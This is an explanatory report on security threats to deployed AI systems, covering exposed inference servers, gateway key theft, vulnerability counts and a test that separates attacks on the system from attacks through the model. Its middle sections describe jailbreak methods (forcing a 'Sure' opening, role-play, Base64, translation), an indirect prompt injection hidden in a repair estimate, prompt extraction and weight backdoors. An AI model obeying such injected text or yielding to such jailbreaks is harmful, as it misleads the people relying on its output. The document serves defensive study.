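# Malware and Unauthorised Access as Threats to Deployed AI Models

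## The parts of a deployed AI system and what attackers want from them

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the servers, files, software, accounts and data that let people or programs use it. Like anything else on a network, it faces the long-standing threats of malware and unauthorised access. Malware is software written to act against the interests of the owner of the machine it runs on. Unauthorised access is use of a system, or any of its parts or capabilities, without the owner's permission. Neither requires the attacker to fool the model, whereas jailbreaks and prompt injection work through the text the model reads.

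The model is only one of the things to protect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines a language-model system to include prompts, stored documents, memory, connections to tools, monitoring and the human operators. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, likewise treat any AI model in use, even a simple regression model, as a software component inside a larger system of sensors, data stores and other programs.

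### One request, from the user and back

A hypothetical insurance company downloaded an open model with 70 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), and fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on its own past claims. It runs the fine-tuned model on a rented cloud server. For hard questions, it pays to use an outside provider's stronger model. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the term "private deployment" for a model that runs in an environment the customer controls, and describe this arrangement as common in finance, healthcare and government. As an ordinary customer of the outside provider, the insurer sends text and receives text and a bill, but cannot see the machines that process its requests.

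A claims handler signs in to a web application and asks whether a policy covers stock on the ground floor of a flooded warehouse. The application stores the handler's login session and past conversations. It places the question after a system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, and sends both to an AI gateway.

A gateway is software that passes requests to several models or providers and holds the API keys for them. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service and be billed for it. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, gives programs a single interface to more than a hundred models. Real Python's *LiteLLM* describes the gateway's customers as teams that want one key for all the models they use. LiteLLM's *Getting Started* shows that the provider's real key is stored in the gateway's settings, while teams and users get "virtual keys" with spending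 limits. Users therefore never see the provider's key, but an attacker who takes over the gateway gets the real keys and can read every prompt that passes through it.

The warehouse question is routine, so the gateway sends it to the insurer's own inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests with the model. One copy of the weights is stored on the server's disk. A second stays in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised processors (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic, for as long as the service runs. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the popular inference server vLLM, gives the example of a 13-billion-parameter model on a 40-gigabyte accelerator. The weights take up about 65% of the memory. Close to 30% goes to the KV cache, the intermediate results that the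 server keeps for each request so that the model need not process the earlier text again. Each token (a word or a piece of one) adds 800 kilobytes to this cache, so a single request of 2,048 tokens can fill 1.6 gigabytes. The insurer's weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it has to rent a machine with several accelerators.

Most of the private data in use is in that memory too. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Here is a GIFT* that the server's main processor schedules the work and moves data without inspecting its content, while the accelerators process users' text. One rented machine therefore holds the weights, the text several claims handlers are submitting at that moment, and a great deal of computing power.

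The model's first output is a request for a search. The application searches the company's document store, finds the policy and a surveyor's report, adds the relevant passages to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model by the same route. Other tools can take actions, such as entering a payment recommendation in the claims system. The application needs its own login for each tool, so an intruder who controls the application can do whatever those logins allow, even without using the model.

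The answer then returns through the gateway to the claims handler's screen. LiteLLM offers central logging and can send both prompts and answers to outside monitoring services. The surveyor's report may now be in the document store, in accelerator memory, in the gateway's log and on the computers of a monitoring firm unknown to the claims handler. If the question had been hard, the outside provider would also have a copy.

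### What can go wrong, and the words for it

Computer security classifies harm by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* (2024) takes its definitions of these from NIST, the US standards institute. Confidentiality means that only permitted people can see information. The insurer loses it if an intruder copies the medical reports submitted by claimants. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information. The insurer loses it if an intruder adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to recommend refusing every large flood claim. Availability means timely and reliable access. It is lost when the intruder's programs fill the accelerators and claims staff have to wait for answers.

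Stealing computing power is a common crime that fits this scheme badly. If an intruder uses the insurer's accelerators only at night, when they would otherwise be idle, no data leaks, nothing changes and staff notice no delay, but the intruder is still using the insurer's hardware for their own business. NIST's *information security* entry covers this case because it includes unauthorised use alongside unauthorised access and disclosure. Zhou and colleagues cover it by combining cost and availability into a single security goal.

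A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and NIST counts weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code. A server that works as designed is vulnerable in this sense if its owner has put it on the internet without a password. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The most valuable exploits give remote code execution, which lets an attacker run instructions of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

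A credential is anything that proves an identity to a machine, such as a password, an API key or a login token. Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Software can get one right and the other wrong. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in Open WebUI, a chat interface for self-hosted models, that let signed-in users with permission only to read a channel pin and unpin messages there, because the software checked for the wrong permission.

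Lateral movement means moving from the first compromised machine to others, usually with credentials found on the first. Exfiltration means copying data out of the victim's systems. At the insurer, an intruder might exploit a vulnerability in the gateway, find a login for the rented server in the gateway's settings, move to that server, and exfiltrate a month of claims.

### Who breaks in

The least ambitious intruders want free computing power. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues note in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* that anyone can use an inference server left open to the internet, at its owner's expense. Some intruders run models on the server, while others install cryptominers, programs unrelated to AI that use its computing power to generate digital currency.

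Resellers want access that they can sell on. Girnus and colleagues describe a product on the criminal market that its sellers advertised as a self-hosted model but that was actually a wrapper around several legitimate AI services. They call this sort of repackaging standard practice in the trade. Such a seller would want the insurer's key to the outside provider in order to resell access to that provider's service.

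Data thieves target the document stores and the logs. Girnus and colleagues sampled documents from Chroma databases that their owners had left open and found what looked like personal and corporate records. The researchers used a language model to sort the documents, with no human check, and advise taking the result "with a large pinch of salt".

Zhou and colleagues rank model weights, along with the adapters made for individual customers, as a provider's most valuable assets. The insurer's model is a slightly modified version of one that anyone can download, so a thief with a choice would target the outside provider. The insurer would mind losing only whatever information from past claims its fine-tuning put into the model.

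Saboteurs want the system to work badly. Smith and Ingram give the examples of slowing it down, flooding its output with false alarms and degrading its accuracy. They argue that an attacker who already has access to the computers can often do these things more easily than one who relies on mathematically crafted inputs. A fraud ring that wanted the insurer to pay false claims would be a saboteur.

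Spies are harder to detect, and there is little public evidence about them. Kaspersky reports that in the second quarter of 2026 an advanced persistent threat (APT) group, meaning an organised and often state-backed team, exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building applications around models. It calls this one of the first cases of an APT group attacking AI technology.

Some attackers already have access to the system because they help run it or sell its services. Shi and colleagues design a defence against an administrator at the hosting company who collects customers' data for training. Zhou and colleagues also treat providers and resellers as attackers if they read customers' text, substitute a different model or misreport usage.

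One intruder may have several of these aims at once. The security company VulnCheck keeps real, vulnerable machines online to see what happens to them. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that attackers who got in through Langflow harvested credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, then installed cryptominers and tried to move to other machines.

### Why AI deployments attract them

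AI hardware is expensive, and one gateway may hold the keys to all the AI services a company uses. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranks open access to costly computing and leaked API credentials among the gravest risks for AI software, ahead of the flaws that traditional web scanners look for. A configuration file accidentally exposed to the internet can reveal which providers a company uses, the keys for them, and enough about its internal machines for an attacker to plan the next step.

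The software is also young. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 688 open-source projects that developers use to build and run AI systems. Of these, 124 date from 2023, 142 from 2024, 262 from 2025 and 148 from the first quarter of 2026. Established projects also change quickly. Shi and colleagues found that vLLM has 146,000 lines of code, draws on 244 software libraries and took in 7,500 sets of changes within a year. Yang and colleagues add that individuals and small teams without much security expertise often run such software, and that its irregular version numbers stop tools from correctly checking whether a machine has the latest fix.

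Young projects repeat one another's mistakes. Dong and colleagues found nine published flaws, across five projects, in which loading a model file could run code hidden inside it. They then built a tool that searches elsewhere for equivalents of a known flaw, and it found more than 20 new flaws.

The most detailed count of flaws by component comes from a report by Girnus and colleagues. Their employer, Trend Micro, which sells security products, published it on 3 March 2026. They searched the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, as it stood on 28 January 2026, and found 6,086 entries from 2018 to 2025 that affect AI systems. Of these, 2,130 were from 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024.

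| Component | Flaws, 2018–2025 | Rated high or critical | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and other AI hardware | 3,127 | 18% | Nvidia drivers, CUDA libraries |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 32.9% | TensorFlow, PyTorch |
| Language-model tools and applications | 1,243 | 45.1% | vLLM, Langflow, Dify |
| Model serving and validation | 876 | 40.3% | inference engines |
| Data pipelines | 755 | 27% | data intake and preparation |
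| Agents | 363 | 40.5% | limits on what an agent may execute |
| Supply chain | 114 | 46.5% | package managers, model registries |
| MCP servers | 102 | 38.2% | connectors between models and tools |

The rows add up to more than the total because the categories overlap. Nearly half of the entries have no severity score, so the true shares of serious flaws are probably higher. The hardware row is large partly because it includes graphics drivers, which also run on many computers that never load a model. The totals also depend on how hard people look for flaws. Entries more than doubled in 2021 because Google audited TensorFlow, its own framework, that year.

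Counts of AI vulnerabilities depend heavily on what is included. Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026), a later report and also from a vendor, gives 935 flaws, 119 of them critical, in AI and language-model services for the second quarter of 2026. That is ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025, which implies about 90 flaws in that quarter, while Trend Micro's total for 2025 averages more than 500 a quarter. Both companies report steep growth, but they clearly count different things.

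Attackers use only a small part of what these catalogues list. Garrity counted 495 vulnerabilities, across all kinds of software, that first became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. AI products accounted for 28 of them, and content management systems, which run many ordinary websites, accounted for a third. Neither the catalogues nor Garrity's count includes servers that their owners left open without a password, because the CVE list doesn't record that kind of mistake.

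## Attacks on the system and attacks through the model

A fraud ring that wants the insurer to pay a false flood claim could steal an administrator's password, sign in to the claims system and change the recommendation. It could instead submit a photograph altered to make a model report flood damage where there is none. Stealing the password is an attack on the system because it exploits a flaw or lapse in the software, hardware, accounts or people around the model. Submitting the photograph is an attack through the model because it exploits how the model responds to its input. An attack that exploits what a model's answers reveal is also an attack through the model.

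These definitions classify attacks by the attacker's means, not aims. Malware infections and break-ins are attacks on the system. But someone with only an ordinary account who talks a model into a forbidden task has also gained unauthorised access in a broad sense, because the owner has not permitted that use. If claimants' medical reports turn up for sale, that alone doesn't show which kind of attack leaked them.

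### How attacks through the model work

Evasion means changing an input so that a model gets it wrong, often in a way that a person wouldn't notice. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known example from 2013, in which faint noise added to a picture of a school bus led a model to label it an ostrich. An attacker who has a copy of the model can find such noise by computing a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. One of the simplest recipes, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel a small step in whichever direction makes the error grow:

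$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the model's error, $\varepsilon$ the size of the step and $x'$ the altered image.

Attackers without a copy of the model can query it many times and work out from its answers which changes help, or they can train a substitute, attack that, and hope the same image fools the target. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, report that recent query-based techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, however, attributes the high success rates in research papers to common experimental mistakes, and finds the same attacks less effective against commercial cloud services.

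A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are plain instructions that tell the model to begin its reply with "Sure", forbid it to refuse, or give it a character to play. Others translate the request into a less common language or encode it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Vassilev and colleagues give two explanations for why these work: training a model to follow instructions can conflict with training it to refuse, and safety training covers a narrower range of text than the model can understand.

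Prompt injection means placing instructions in text or other content that a model reads, so that the model follows them. It is direct if the user types the instructions, and indirect if they sit in a document or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a claimant could add a line to a repair estimate telling the insurer's model to recommend full payment, and a claims handler who innocently asked the model about the claim would get a corrupted answer. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database treats part of a visitor's entry as a command.

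*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, uses "prompt injection" for jailbreaks as well, because "jailbreak" describes a result rather than a method. Keeping the terms separate is useful in practice because a jailbreaker is the model's own user, whom the operator can identify and ban, while whoever writes an indirect injection may never have had an account.

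Extraction means learning something confidential from a model's answers. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that someone took part in a study of a rare disease. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so a simple attack is to measure the model's error on the record and guess that it was in the training data if the error is below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples.

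Language models sometimes repeat their training data word for word. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving the model a single sentence to continue. System prompts can leak similarly, and for some combinations of model and dataset, a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the prompts. An attacker can also use a model's answers to work out some of its weights or to train an imitation of it.

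### Three meanings of "through the outputs"

Saying that all these attacks work through the model's outputs can mean three things. An attacker may steer the output, as with the altered photograph, the jailbreak and the doctored repair estimate. An attacker may learn from the output, even if the model answers every question correctly and misleads nobody. Or an attacker may harm someone who relies on the output, such as a claims handler who approves a payment because the model recommended it.

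Steering the model's output and learning from it are the only marks of an attack through the model. Harm to someone who relies on the output is not a mark, because both kinds of attack can cause it. An intruder who controls the insurer's gateway could rewrite the model's answers before they reach the claims handler, who would then act on a false recommendation even though the model had given a sound one. Smith and Ingram describe a similar attack on the input side, where an attacker who can alter the software that rescales numbers before they reach the model can skew its results without touching the model or designing a deceptive input.

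### A replacement test

Suppose someone replaced the model's calculations with a program that returned the same fixed text for every input, but left the files, the software that loads them, the accounts, the keys and the connected tools unchanged. In most cases, an attack that would still work is an attack on the system, and one that would fail is an attack through the model.

A thief who found the insurer's API key for the outside provider could use the insurer's account, and the provider would bill the insurer for every request. This is an attack on the system because it would work even if the model gave the same one-sentence reply every time.

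An attack that hides code in a model file also still works if fixed text replaces the model's answers. Some file formats let a file run code as the inference server loads it, before the model has answered anything. Kiribuchi and colleagues list the types of data and model on which researchers have demonstrated each attack, and for code hidden in a model file they enter "any". The same download can also contain a backdoor in the weights, which makes the model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. The backdoor would be harmless if fixed text replaced the model's answers.

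The jailbreak fails after the swap because the replacement program can give only one reply. The adversarial image also fails, because a photograph altered to look like flood damage gets the same reply as any other photograph.

The test also separates attacks that look alike from outside. A flood of ordinary requests can overwhelm a server no matter what program answers them. Vassilev and colleagues describe the energy-latency attack, which can exhaust a server with inputs chosen to make a model do unusually heavy computation. A fixed-text program would not do this computation, so this is an attack through the model. Attackers have in effect run the test by attacking decoy servers that had no model.

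The test has weaknesses, though. A reseller of stolen access would soon lose customers if every answer were identical, so anyone applying the test has to consider whether the theft would succeed and ignore whether it would be profitable.

Attacks that need both a compliant model and careless software are harder to classify. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications around models, in which an arithmetic component could run arbitrary code. If an attacker's question leads the model to write harmful code and the component runs it, replacing the model's response with fixed text would stop the attack. The test would therefore classify it as an attack through the model, although LangChain's maintainers could end it by correcting their software. The test shows that the attack needs the model's response, but not that the response is the only thing at fault. The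 same difficulty affects promptware, which consists of injected instructions that behave like malware.

The test gives the wrong answer in at least one case. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks by measuring the electromagnetic signals a device gives off while running them. A fixed-text program would give off no useful signals, so by the test this looks like an attack through the model. But the researchers exploited a hardware leak and did not need the information in the model's answers. This makes it an attack on the system under the definitions, which should take precedence when the test disagrees with them.

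### Where researchers draw the line

NIST's catalogue, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". For predictive models, which classify things or estimate numbers, these are evasion, poisoning (corrupting the training data or the model) and attacks on privacy. For generative models, they are poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues say many AI systems are also open to attacks resembling traditional ones, including attacks on the platforms that run them, but leave those to existing cybersecurity catalogues.

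This division of labour does not imply that some attacks matter more than others. The same catalogue advises defenders to consider the whole range of weak points, including software, networks and storage. Its boundary also differs slightly from the one drawn above, since it includes the electromagnetic measurements under model extraction.

Kiribuchi and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that ordinary protections, such as those against unauthorised network access, are already in place. They exclude model theft by an intruder unless it interferes with AI-specific processes. This scope suits a guide to unfamiliar attacks, but a reader who used its list of eleven attacks as a complete checklist could leave a server open to the internet without failing any item.

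Even so, the list includes attacks that need no deceptive input, such as code hidden in a model file and Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to one part of a memory chip changes data stored nearby. According to the guide's own comparison, NIST's list has no equivalent for the hidden code. An AI specialist could therefore leave malicious model files out of a catalogue of attacks because they look like ordinary malware, while an ordinary security team may not think of a model as something that can run code.

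*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes AI security, which concerns intentional attacks, from AI safety, which concerns unintended harm. Stolen weights and prompt injection both fall under security, so this distinction does not help tell them apart.

Smith and Ingram note that intruders have traditionally sought to enter a network, gain more privileges, move to other machines and steal data. When the network contains an AI system, they can also try to control what it produces. Their access gives them more direct ways to achieve most of the aims studied in research on adversarial inputs. For example, they can edit the weights or corrupt the incoming data to cause wrong answers, or look for the training data where the company stores it. Smith and Ingram sort the possible targets into models, data, software infrastructure, the run-time environment and hardware.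 They add that most frameworks for testing AI systems by simulated attack concentrate on the model, and so would miss many of these targets.

Smith and Ingram claim that intrusion is often the more practical route, "assuming cyber access", but getting that access may be the hardest part. Any claimant can upload a photograph to the insurer, while few can log in to its servers. If the insurer has left a server open, intrusion is probably easier than designing a deceptive image, but if it has secured its machines well, an attacker may have only the photograph. Which route is more practical depends on the deployment, and Smith and Ingram do not measure how often each case arises.

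MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, covers both kinds of attack in one catalogue, ATLAS. It built ATLAS as an AI counterpart to ATT&CK, its long-standing catalogue of how intruders behave. Both list tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attack in ATLAS may begin with reading the victim's published research and collecting tools, much as a conventional intruder would scan a network. ATLAS lists jailbreaks and prompt injection alongside compromised suppliers and unsafe files that a user might open.

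A single scheme for both kinds of attack is useful because one incident can involve several techniques. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to find chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers depended. To a defender trying to interrupt an attack, these chokepoints matter more than whether each step deceived a model.

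ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counted 33 case studies in September 2025, and a later count by EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives 57. The September release also began grading each technique by the evidence for its use. The grade "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham (2026) reports that ATLAS has added a filter for these grades, which makes laboratory results easier to identify. Vassilev and colleagues point out that several evasion case studies in ATLAS, including one against the security company Cylance's malware detector, were also demonstrations by researchers rather than attacks by criminals.

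### Whether real attackers compute gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines the gap between laboratory attacks and real crime. The idea came after a 2022 research seminar where industry participants kept saying that "real attackers guess". The team, drawn from universities and companies, looked for evidence that anyone outside research used the mathematical methods common in the academic literature.

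They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. The system sends pages it cannot classify with confidence to human analysts. The study's slides give about 9,000 such pages for July 2022, while Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600 in their account of the study. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined 100 evasive pages closely and found cropping, masking and blurring, which anyone with an image editor could do.

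In a 2021 contest, teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually count queries, which leaves out the working time a criminal would also need. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and classed 88 as research on attacking or defending machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

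Attackers of real systems also have to get past more than a model. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. It responds with a delay, so a spammer can't easily learn which change to a message made the difference. The authors argue that attackers prefer the easiest method that works, so they have little reason to calculate the perfect disturbance to one component.

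The evidence is suggestive but has gaps. Victims may not notice a subtle evasion, let alone report it to a public database. The phishing sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so analysts would not have seen a gradient attack good enough to make the detector confident that a page was harmless. The paper's slides acknowledge this kind of limit at the end, where the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

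Later work has mostly repeated the claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that no concrete evidence exists of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new search for evidence. A model is also not safe just because an attacker lacks its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep whichever helped most and repeat. Gradients make this process more efficient by indicating which changes are likely to help.

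The strongest reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that language models made it easy to attack in plain text. Their cases involve classifiers, which took either mathematics or considerable knowledge of the field to evade. Against a chatbot, an attacker can type a request, see what happens and rephrase it. An indirect injection only requires writing a sentence where the model will read it. Vassilev and colleagues describe jailbreak methods, including role-play and translation, that require no programming and no copy of the model.

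This reply does not refute the literal claim. An attacker who tries one wording after another is guessing, just as the seminar participants said. But the reply weakens any inference from "attackers don't compute gradients" to "attacks through the model are rare". If attackers choose the easiest method, and that is now a well-phrased sentence, the economic argument implies that there will be more of these attacks.

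Attackers may still benefit from mathematical methods they can't carry out themselves. Vassilev and colleagues describe strings of text that are found by gradient search on models with public weights and also work on closed models. One skilled person could find such a string and others could paste it in. Attackers can also automate the guessing by using one model to write jailbreaks and another to judge whether they worked.

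### The two kinds compared

The table shows how the two kinds of attack usually differ in practice, which is what matters most to someone running a deployed model. Some attacks don't fit this pattern.

| | Attack on the system | Attack through the model |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | Software, hardware, an account or a person | The model's handling of an input, or the secrecy of what its answers can reveal |
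| Access needed | A flaw within reach, a working credential, or a victim who installs something harmful | Often just permission to send input, or a place to write text that the model will read |
| Repeatability | High, until someone closes the flaw or cancels the credential | Variable: the same words may fail once and work on the next attempt |
| Does a patch end it? | Usually, for that flaw, though an intruder may already be inside | Seldom: retraining and filters make success less likely |
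| Traces left | Logins, new programs, altered files, unusual network traffic | Prompts and answers, which may resemble ordinary use |
| Who can fix it | The software's maintainers and the system's operator | The model's developer, with the application's builder able to limit the damage |

Foundjem and colleagues published a similar comparison, in which attacks specific to machine learning require knowledge of data science as well as skill in exploiting systems. That is true of gradient-based evasion but not of role-play or a sentence hidden in a repair estimate, so the table has no row for expertise.

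The two kinds of attack differ most in the row on patches. A programmer can often find the faulty line that let an intruder in, correct it and check that the same exploit no longer works. A model's weights contain no equivalent line. Vassilev and colleagues note that defences for models tend to be supported by experiments rather than proofs, and that new attacks have repeatedly defeated them. One team got around 13 published defences against evasion. But patches don't stop an intruder who has a stolen password, and they protect only the machines whose owners install them.

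Traces are less reliable than they may appear in the table. An intruder who signs in with a valid key can look just like the customer who owns it. If the operator keeps a gateway log, it may contain the complete text of a prompt injection, but someone has to know what to look for to find it.

The insurer can cancel a stolen key within minutes and update a vulnerable gateway itself, but it can't retrain the outside provider's model to resist a new jailbreak. It can still limit what the model's answers trigger, for example by requiring a claims handler to check the evidence before the company makes any payment. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing applications this way, on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people will sometimes produce malicious output.

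## Servers left open and flaws in serving software

Suppose the insurer runs its claims model with Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own machines, and a technician has left the server open to the internet with no password. A stranger who finds it might ask the model a harmless question or might take over the whole machine, and people would call both unauthorised access. The harm depends on whether the stranger can reach the model's answers, the commands that manage models, the host machine or the weights.

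### Four grades of access

A stranger with access to answers can send prompts and read the replies at the insurer's expense. Ollama can also pass requests to larger models in the cloud, so the stranger may run up a bill there too. The stranger can't reach the claims, because the insurer's application searches the document store and the inference server does not. If the technician had left the application open instead, the stranger could ask it for the claims. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed Ollama servers by a security company's research team, gives "List the configuration files in the documentation" as an example of an innocent-sounding request that such a system would carry out.

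Ollama accepts management commands and questions through the same interface and requires no password for either. A stranger could delete the claims model, which would stop the service until the insurer restored a copy. They could also create a model with the same name and a different system prompt, and claims handlers would keep using it without noticing.

An intruder with access to the host machine can run code on it remotely (remote code execution) and can reach any stored logins and the text that claims handlers are submitting. Gaining this access normally requires a flaw in the software or a feature that runs code on request.

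Someone with management access might be able to steal the claims model's weights without controlling the machine, because Ollama has a command that uploads a model to an outside registry.

### Whether using an open server is unauthorised

The insurer had neither permitted strangers to use its server nor blocked them. Public websites also answer strangers without a password, and their visitors aren't considered intruders. The lack of a password therefore doesn't settle whether access was unauthorised, and American and British law approach that question differently.

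The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information from it. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court held that he did not exceed his authorised access, because he was entitled to access that part of the database and his reasons for doing so did not matter.

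Justice Barrett's opinion, quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, calls this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. Lawfare points to a footnote suggesting that the gate might be authentication, such as a password check. If so, the insurer's server has no gate, and a stranger who queries the model does not violate this provision.

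The objection is that this leaves the insurer unprotected even against someone who knows the server is private. A notice reading "claims staff only" might not help. According to *Justices Clarify Scope of Anti Hacking Law*, a legal commentary, another footnote in the opinion leaves open whether contracts and policies can act as gates or only technical barriers can. EFF, the digital-rights group, reads the opinion as making it hard for a company to create a criminal offence through the wording of its terms of service. A rule broad enough to protect the insurer's notice could also make it a crime to break a website's terms.

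In Britain, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies even to a server with no access controls. A person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from anyone who does. A stranger who sends a question to a model on an insurer's open server therefore breaks the law if the insurer has not consented and the stranger knows that.

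If the owner of an open server has not said who may use it, it is hard to prove what a stranger knew about the owner's wishes. The offence of unauthorised access also covers a great deal of harmless conduct. Wilson (2019), in *Computer (Mis)use and the Law*, a doctoral thesis critical of the offence, recounts that it was originally justified on the ground that digital trespass was a new kind of wrong because it compromised the integrity of a computer, program or system. Asking an open model for a poem uses someone else's electricity but does not alter the computer, the program or the data.

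The deeper someone's access to a server goes, the easier it is to infer what the owner would want. A stranger might honestly mistake a model left open on the internet for a free public service, since some people do offer them, but no one could believe that an insurer wanted its claims model deleted or a cryptominer installed.

### Why so many servers are open

SentinelLABS explains that Ollama by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to every network the machine is connected to. People change it, for example, to use a model on an office server from a laptop, and nothing then prompts them to add a password.

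Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) note in *InferD* that the documentation for Ray, a program that spreads AI work over a cluster of machines, describes its control panel as having no login by design, because a firewall around the cluster is expected to keep strangers out. They argue that open servers are a predictable result of software designed for a trusted network that the operator must provide.

LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) blames the software's makers. It argues that most people who run Ollama are developers, researchers or hobbyists who follow the quick-start instructions and will never set up a separate login system in front of it, so the makers should "ship secure defaults". Ollama's initial default is already secure, but the program does not turn on a login when the owner opens the server to other machines.

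Owners may also not realise that they have left a server open. Yang and colleagues point out that established tools for identifying software on a network largely lack entries for AI programs. A company that scans its own machines could therefore miss an Ollama server that anyone can find with a specialised search engine.

### How many there are

Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) report the widest published count of internet-connected services for running or using models in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. They searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for 15 popular programs, identifying each by features visible from outside, such as its usual port (the numbered channel on which a program listens) or the title of its web page. As of 20 April 2025, FOFA listed 320,102 matching services, including 155,423 for Ollama, 37,242 for Open WebUI and 6,077 for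 vLLM. In samples checked by hand, an average of 2.8% of matches were wrong.

A reachable service may still require a login, so the researchers sent the services 158 commands from the programs' documentation without a password. Only seven of the 37,242 Open WebUI services responded. Ollama services responded far more often, though the rate varied widely by command.

| Request sent to 155,423 Ollama services | Share that responded |
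|---|---|
| Report the software version | 14.48% |
| List the models now running | 14.40% |
| Describe a model | 9.94% |
| List the models installed | 4.50% |
| Copy a model | 1.28% |
| Delete a model | 0.20% |
| Generate text | 0.19% |

About 22,500 Ollama servers returned their version to a stranger, while about 300 responded to a request for text. The 300 probably understates how many were usable, since a request for text fails unless it names a model that the server has. The figure for deletion is also hard to interpret, because the researchers say they sent only harmless, read-only requests. A response to the deletion command therefore doesn't prove that a stranger could have deleted anything.

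These rates are much lower than those first circulated. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that 80% of sampled Ollama servers responded and 57% answered requests for text. The published version gives the sample as 877 servers instead of 384, with the same 309 responding, and discards more than half of those responses as uninformative stock replies. That leaves 15% of the sample, close to the rate for all 155,423 servers.

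The total of 320,102 is also flawed as a count of careless owners. More than 6,000 of the services shared just two internet addresses and one web domain, which appeared to belong to a sushi business. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the services were mass-produced from a template. Many other services had security certificates issued to "localhost", a machine's name for itself, which suggested to the researchers that the owners expected no outside visitors.

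Later counts of Ollama servers alone vary with the period they cover. SentinelLABS, working with the scanning company Censys, saw 175,108 different servers over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, found nearly 20,000 listed in Shodan, another search engine for connected machines. The number of servers exposed long enough to be dependable targets is probably in the low tens of thousands, with many more open briefly.

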